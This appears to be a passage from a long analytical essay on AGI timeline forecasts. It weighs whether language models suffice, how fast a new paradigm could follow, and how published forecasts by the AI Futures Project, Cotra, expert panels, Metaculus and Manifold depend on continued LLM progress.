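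Unlimited attempts make eventual success more likely, but they don't show when it would come. The two changes of direction also both kept the pre-trained transformer, so they are better evidence about adding to LLMs than about replacing them. Demski admits that his estimate depends heavily on whom he has talked to lately. His median for superintelligence is decades away after conversations with Benson-Tilsen, but less than ten years away after conversations with people who expect it soon. Informed people can evidently find both cases persuasive, which is a reason to give each substantial weight.

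### From discovery to AGI

Alexander considers the two-year lag plausible, even though five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, because developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the data centres, so a company willing to bet on a new design in 2030 could quickly give it enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain.

Byrnes thinks the lag could be shorter still. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that the next paradigm will still look irrelevant to AGI zero to two years before it reaches superintelligence, and that the research in between will take at most about 30 person-years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario based on LLMs, which puts the same research at millions of person-years. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a system of human ability from scratch, using a thousandth of the computing power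 that LLM training was using in 2022.

His main reason is that he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, which the brain has and LLMs lack, so little work would remain once researchers had found it. He adds that LLMs get useful abilities early by imitating human text, while a brain-like system would have to start from nothing. For most of its development it would do nothing that LLMs didn't already do better, so few people would pay attention. By the time it could do useful intellectual work on its own, he thinks, it would have nearly all the parts it needed to surpass people. He compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled human player and very little more to make far better than any human. Developers could also run such a system faster than a brain, enlarge it and copy it.

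In this scenario the world would get little warning. Byrnes expects the system to go from obscurity to superintelligence before anyone has put it to much practical use, possibly within a single training run. If he is right, the lack of an impressive rival to LLMs today is only weak evidence that AGI is far away. But it isn't evidence for his scenario either, since there would also be no impressive rival if nobody were close to discovering such an algorithm.

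The first comment on the post gives several reasons to expect a slower transition. Developers would probably find a weaker and less efficient version first, and could combine it with LLMs or train it partly by imitation to make it useful earlier. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on one graphics card, somebody would probably use a large data centre to train a system that automated much of AI research. A simple central idea can also take years to develop. The commenter thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern LLMs work, yet they took many years to develop. Even the AlphaZero comparison suggests a gap, because the commenter estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute.

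The commenter's account fits the history of AI better. Byrnes's fast scenario depends on a brain-like algorithm that nobody has, so no one can check how much work it would need. But the lag matters less to a 2035 forecast than the disagreement might suggest. The forecast in the example rises from 56% to 60% with no lag and falls to 49% with a five-year lag.

A short lag also doesn't mean that AGI will come soon. Byrnes puts the wait for the next paradigm at "probably 5 to 25 years", and doubts that anyone will get there in less than five. If every year in that range were equally likely, which he doesn't claim, the chance of AGI by 2035 would be about 25%, compared with 44% from Alexander's rule with a two-year lag. Byrnes answers critics who say that someone would already have found such a powerful idea by arguing that people can miss simple ideas for a long time. His examples include wheels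 on suitcases and Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect, which cleared up decades of confusion. These examples show that an undiscovered idea could be simple, but also that researchers may take decades to notice it.

### Whether discoveries will speed up or slow down

Lindy's Law assumes that the future search will resemble the past one. One reason to doubt this is that developers may not be able to keep increasing compute so quickly. Vladimir Nesov estimated in a February 2025 comment on Wyeth's *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (2025) that training systems costing $150 billion could provide about 2,000 times GPT-4's training compute by 2028. He thought that increasing compute further on the same schedule would require much better capabilities, presumably because nobody would pay for it otherwise.

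This problem would be worst in the cases where AGI needs something new. If LLMs disappoint investors, money for alternatives may dry up too, and the wait could be longer than the rule predicts. But LLMs could fall short of AGI and still make a lot of money, in which case companies could afford both the search for alternatives and the computers for it.

The effect of slower growth in compute also depends on how researchers find new designs. If discoveries depend on continued growth in compute, and that growth falls to a third of its present pace after 2030, the three years from 2030 to 2033 would count as one. Researchers would then have five effective years to make the discovery instead of seven, and the forecast for 2035 would fall from 56% to about 52%. If discoveries depend instead on how many experiments researchers can run, the forecast would fall less, because researchers in 2033 would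 still have far more computing power than they had in 2017.

Growth in the number of researchers suggests a shorter wait. Alexander thinks later discoveries are harder to make, but that a growing field has more people looking for them, and that these effects usually cancel out. He regards Lindy's Law as an upper bound on the wait because AI has grown unusually fast for a scientific field. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post about Davidson's work, makes a related argument. If the number of people interested in the date of AGI grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them will live during the last doubling, so a typical one should expect a short wait.

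Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose research effort has doubled every three years since 2017 and continues to do so. The next seven years would then contain more than four times as much research as the last nine, and the chance of finding a successor to the transformer would rise from 44% to 82%. That is higher than the 80% assumed for the case where LLMs are already enough, which is a reason to doubt the result. The calculation treats every researcher-year as equally productive, but most new researchers are improving LLMs, and some of the easiest ideas have already been found.

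AI systems may also add to the research effort. If they doubled the rate of discovery from now on, the seven available years would count as 14. The chances in the second and third cases would rise to 61% and 47%, and the total would rise to 66%. So far, the evidence for a speedup is mostly about making better LLMs. For example, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving almost twice as fast. Searching for a replacement for LLMs may depend more on choosing what to try, and METR found models weaker at judgment than at coding.

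Byrnes expects LLMs to remain research tools, like search engines and programming libraries, and doubts that they will find the next paradigm themselves. In Liron's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, he said that he used to predict that LLMs would "plateau" but now considers that the wrong word. Chess engines still get better at chess, and LLMs could also keep improving without ever matching the brain in certain respects. He also conceded that what LLMs can now do would have surprised him earlier.

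The length of the delay depends on why LLMs fall short. If they only lack a way to keep learning on the job, they could still help search for the missing piece by proposing new designs, writing the code and running thousands of experiments, so a solution might come quickly. If they can't come up with original ideas, as Benson-Tilsen believes, they will be least useful for the most important part of the search.

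## What do published AGI forecasts assume about language models?

Most published forecasts give a single date or distribution covering every route to AGI, and few give a separate date for the case where LLMs fall short. Readers therefore have to infer from the method how a halt in LLM progress would change the forecast. Some forecasters extrapolate LLM capabilities, some extrapolate computing power, and others collect opinions.

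### Forecasts from trends in language-model agents

Forecasts by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rely most heavily on LLMs. They cover three milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is so good at research that a company would rather depend on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which makes it the closest of the three to AGI.

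The project's forecasts changed quickly in 2026. In April its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August his median was November 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

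Their main reason was METR's finding that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. They estimated that AI had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three authors' models, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. They then extrapolated from the new evidence in several ways.

| What they extrapolated | Date for a SAR |
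|---|---|
| AI's research taste (its judgment about what research to do), at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The research speedup gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

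The dates are close together, but the methods are far from independent, because nearly all of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, and all concern LLMs. The August forecast had the same weakness. Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that METR's time horizons, coding speedups and revenue gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. But the revenue comes largely from selling LLMs, so a halt in LLM progress would undermine all three methods.

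The evidence from Anthropic is also hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, which then redacted the most important evidence from their report. Mowshowitz, who had already expected fast progress, thinks some people overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

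A general halt in LLM progress would make the 2027 dates wrong, but it wouldn't necessarily refute the whole forecast. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030. Halstead gave the same chance by January 2050, and Lifland by October 2070. Their medians were only about two years apart, so they disagreed much more about how long it could take if progress was slow. The later dates presumably allow for the possibility that LLMs fall short.

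A halt in pre-training alone might matter much less. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it plausible that post-training could turn today's base models into a SAR. The project's dates therefore depend on LLM agents continuing to improve, but not necessarily on base models getting better at predicting text.

### Forecasts from computing power and opinion

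Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 relies on neural networks but not on LLMs in particular. Cotra used the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, then projected when somebody could afford it. Her lowest estimate was the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for about a billion seconds (32 years), this comes to

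10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

Cotra's highest estimate, about 10⁴¹ operations, counted the computation done by the nervous systems of all our evolutionary ancestors. Her lowest was about 10²⁴, and her estimates for training a neural network of roughly the brain's size fell in between. LLM developers passed 10²⁴ operations years ago without producing AGI, though Cotra had given that estimate little weight.

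Cotra forecast an economic change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, with an overall median of about 2050. AGI could exist for some time before that change happened. According to Sarma and colleagues, analysts who put newer trends into models like hers get central estimates around 2030.

A halt in LLM progress wouldn't change how much computation the brain comparison calls for, but it might delay the forecast date by delaying when anyone could pay for that computation. Sarma and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes about three years. If disappointed investors stopped raising their spending and the price of compute halved every two and a half years, the same increase would take about 17 years.

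Cotra now pays close attention to LLMs. Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 she said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", though she also called for much better evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts instead of extrapolating a trend. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date for it was 2050. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a median date of 2047 under the same assumption.

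These medians don't show what the experts would predict if LLM progress stopped. An expert who expected LLMs to reach AGI slowly would have to reconsider, but one who already expected LLMs to fail would not.

There are two reasons to suspect that the panel's dates are too late. Sarma and colleagues cite research suggesting that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, although the dataset was small. The panel's date of 2050 was within that range in 2026, at 24 years away. The institute's 2025 survey also asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The most confident quarter of experts gave this a chance of at least 81%, and the least confident quarter at most 30%. If Clay accepts the Riemann proof, AI will have solved one more than a decade before that deadline.

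In July 2026, the median prediction on the forecasting website Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the rules, a system must pass a Turing test, show robotic abilities and score well on tests of knowledge and programming to qualify. A separate question about "weakly general AI", which doesn't require robotic abilities, had a median of August 2028.

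Since LLMs already do well on written tests, robotics is probably the main remaining obstacle. If so, a halt in LLM progress would delay the 2032 date mostly by slowing work on robots, many of which now use language models. The median for the harder question was about 2070 in 2020, mid-2030 in early 2025 and about 2033 a year later. LLMs improved rapidly during that last year, yet the median moved later, so forecasters can't simply have been extrapolating LLM benchmarks.

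### Whether scaling continues and whether it is enough

Sarma and colleagues group forecasters by their views on deep learning. Those who think small improvements to current designs are enough expect AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s. Those who think deep learning needs better architectures expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. Those who think deep learning has fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later.

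Their review separates the two questions about scaling but treats them as one disagreement between a "continuation and sufficiency" position and a "plateau and insufficiency" position. Scaling could also continue without being enough, as the middle camp expects, or stop after models had become good enough for developers to reach AGI by other means. Larsen and colleagues think the second outcome might happen if only pre-training stopped.

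The simple model in the August forecast shows how combining these questions can mislead. Lifland and colleagues define coding uplift as how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The wait is then

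5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. If scaling brought slower gains and the doubling time rose to ten months, the date would move to early 2030. But suppose the doubling time stays at five months and uplift can't exceed 10, because LLMs lack some ability that the rest of the job requires. Uplift could follow the forecast exactly for 16 months, until December 2027, and still never reach 20. Even faster growth would only bring it to the ceiling sooner.

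The same problem affects how people respond to news. A forecaster might give current trends an 80% chance of lasting through 2027 and, if they do, a 60% chance of producing TED-AI by then. If we ignore other routes to TED-AI, her forecast is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. A report of faster progress might raise the 80% to 95%, and so the forecast to 57%. But even conclusive evidence that the trends will last can't raise it above 60% unless she also learns something about whether they lead to TED-AI. METR's report on Anthropic provides some evidence of that kind, because it concerns AI's contribution to real research, but it is much better evidence that progress is fast than that nothing needed for TED-AI is missing.

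Sarma and colleagues suggest looking at training runs costing $10 billion or more. Both sides expect the resulting models to score better on benchmarks, so the useful evidence would be whether they also improve on truly new tasks, causal reasoning, and long, multi-step problems.

### Will the first AGI be a language model?

A few forecasting questions are directly about the design of the first AGI. The broadest is Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* Around October 2024, its 267 forecasters gave a median of 95% and a mean of 84.8%, so a minority must have been far more doubtful than the rest. For example, if everyone had answered either 95% or 10%, about one in eight would have answered 10%.

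Traders are less sure about transformers. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the price of *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* fell from 51% on 1 February 2026 to 44% on 23 February. Traders get their money back if AGI hasn't arrived by 2049. To count as a transformer under Manifold's rules, a model must use attention for more than half the work of combining information from different parts of the input. This differs from asking whether the first AGI will be an LLM. LeCun's V-JEPA 2 uses transformers, so an AGI built with his approach could count as "yes", while an LLM that mostly used some other mechanism would count as "no".

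The closest question about LLMs is Manifold's *Will the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) be a large language model (LLM)?* In July 2025, a handful of traders put the chance at 41%. One commenter objected that people would build an AGI, which would then build the superintelligence. In that case, the answer could be "no" even if LLMs were enough for AGI.

Another Manifold market, *Will tweaking current Large Language Models (LLMs) lead us to achieving Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?*, stood at 19% in May 2026. Its creator defines LLMs broadly, allowing memory, extra models for images and software that checks the output, as long as the LLM still makes the decisions. The market closes in 2030, though the creator has said he will extend it if needed. Traders who doubt that he will may be betting partly on whether AGI will arrive by 2030.

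The market *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?* has the opposite fault. A trader pointed out in June 2025 that it can hardly ever resolve to "no", because failure so far doesn't prove that LLMs will never succeed.

Combining the 41% for LLMs with Metaculus's mean of about 85% for deep learning gives about 44% for other deep networks and 15% for everything else. These figures are very close to the weights of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 in the last section's example, but they only weakly support those weights, because the two forecasts come from different groups of people at different times and one concerns superintelligence. The first design to reach AGI also might not be the only one that could. For example, LLMs might be capable of reaching AGI in 2034, but another kind of network might reach it in 2032.

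### How new evidence should change a forecast

An observation should change the weights on the three cases only if it is more likely in some of them than in others. An observation can also change the expected wait within a case. The table gives the direction of each change, assuming nothing else happens at the same time.

| Observation | Case that gains | Date of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model loss stalls at several laboratories, but their products keep improving | A new design within deep learning, slightly | Slightly later |
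| Loss stalls and products also stop improving on new kinds of task | A new design within deep learning and, less strongly, something outside it | Later |
| A non-LLM network matches LLMs on broad tasks | A new design within deep learning | Earlier |
| Continual learning works at scale in an LLM | LLMs and further additions to them | Earlier |
| Continual learning works at scale, but only in another kind of deep network | A new design within deep learning | Earlier |
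| All deep networks stall on one kind of task that AGI requires | Something outside deep learning | Later |

A stall in loss is weak evidence by itself because it could happen in any of the three cases, for example if developers ran short of text or chose cheaper models. If several laboratories stalled, one company's technical problems would be a less likely explanation. The stall would be more worrying if the laboratories had also greatly increased their compute and data. Even then, a forecaster should wait to see whether post-training and longer reasoning had also stopped improving models, since models kept improving during OpenAI's last plateau.

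A successful rival to LLMs should usually bring the forecast date for AGI forward, even though it might look like a defeat for today's AI companies, because researchers would already have found a promising new design. In the last section's example, that case had a 44% chance of producing AGI by 2035. If the rival raised this to 70% and the weights on the cases stayed the same, the overall forecast would rise from 56% to 68%. Someone who already expected LLMs to reach AGI in 2027 would have less reason to change their forecast. A forecaster should also check that the rival didn't learn mainly from an LLM's output, since it might then share the LLM's limits.

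A general-purpose model that could keep learning from only about as much feedback as an employee receives would remove one of the most common reasons for expecting a long delay before AGI. If this learning worked by changing an LLM's weights, developers could keep nearly everything else they had built.

A failure shared by all deep networks would be the strongest reason to forecast a later date. Suppose a forecaster thinks such a failure has a 10% chance of appearing if LLMs are enough, 20% if AGI needs another deep network, and 60% if it needs something outside deep learning. Multiplying these by the weights of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 gives 0.04, 0.09 and 0.09. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.22, gives new weights of about 0.18, 0.41 and 0.41. If the chances within each case stay the same, the forecast for 2035 falls from 56% to 45%.

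The failure would have to persist through serious attempts with different architectures, training tasks and data, and people would have to be able to do the task with the same information. Whether it mattered would depend on the definition of AGI, since a robot's clumsy hands might delay Metaculus's date without delaying a SAR. The delay might be short if a network with a symbolic component could do the task.
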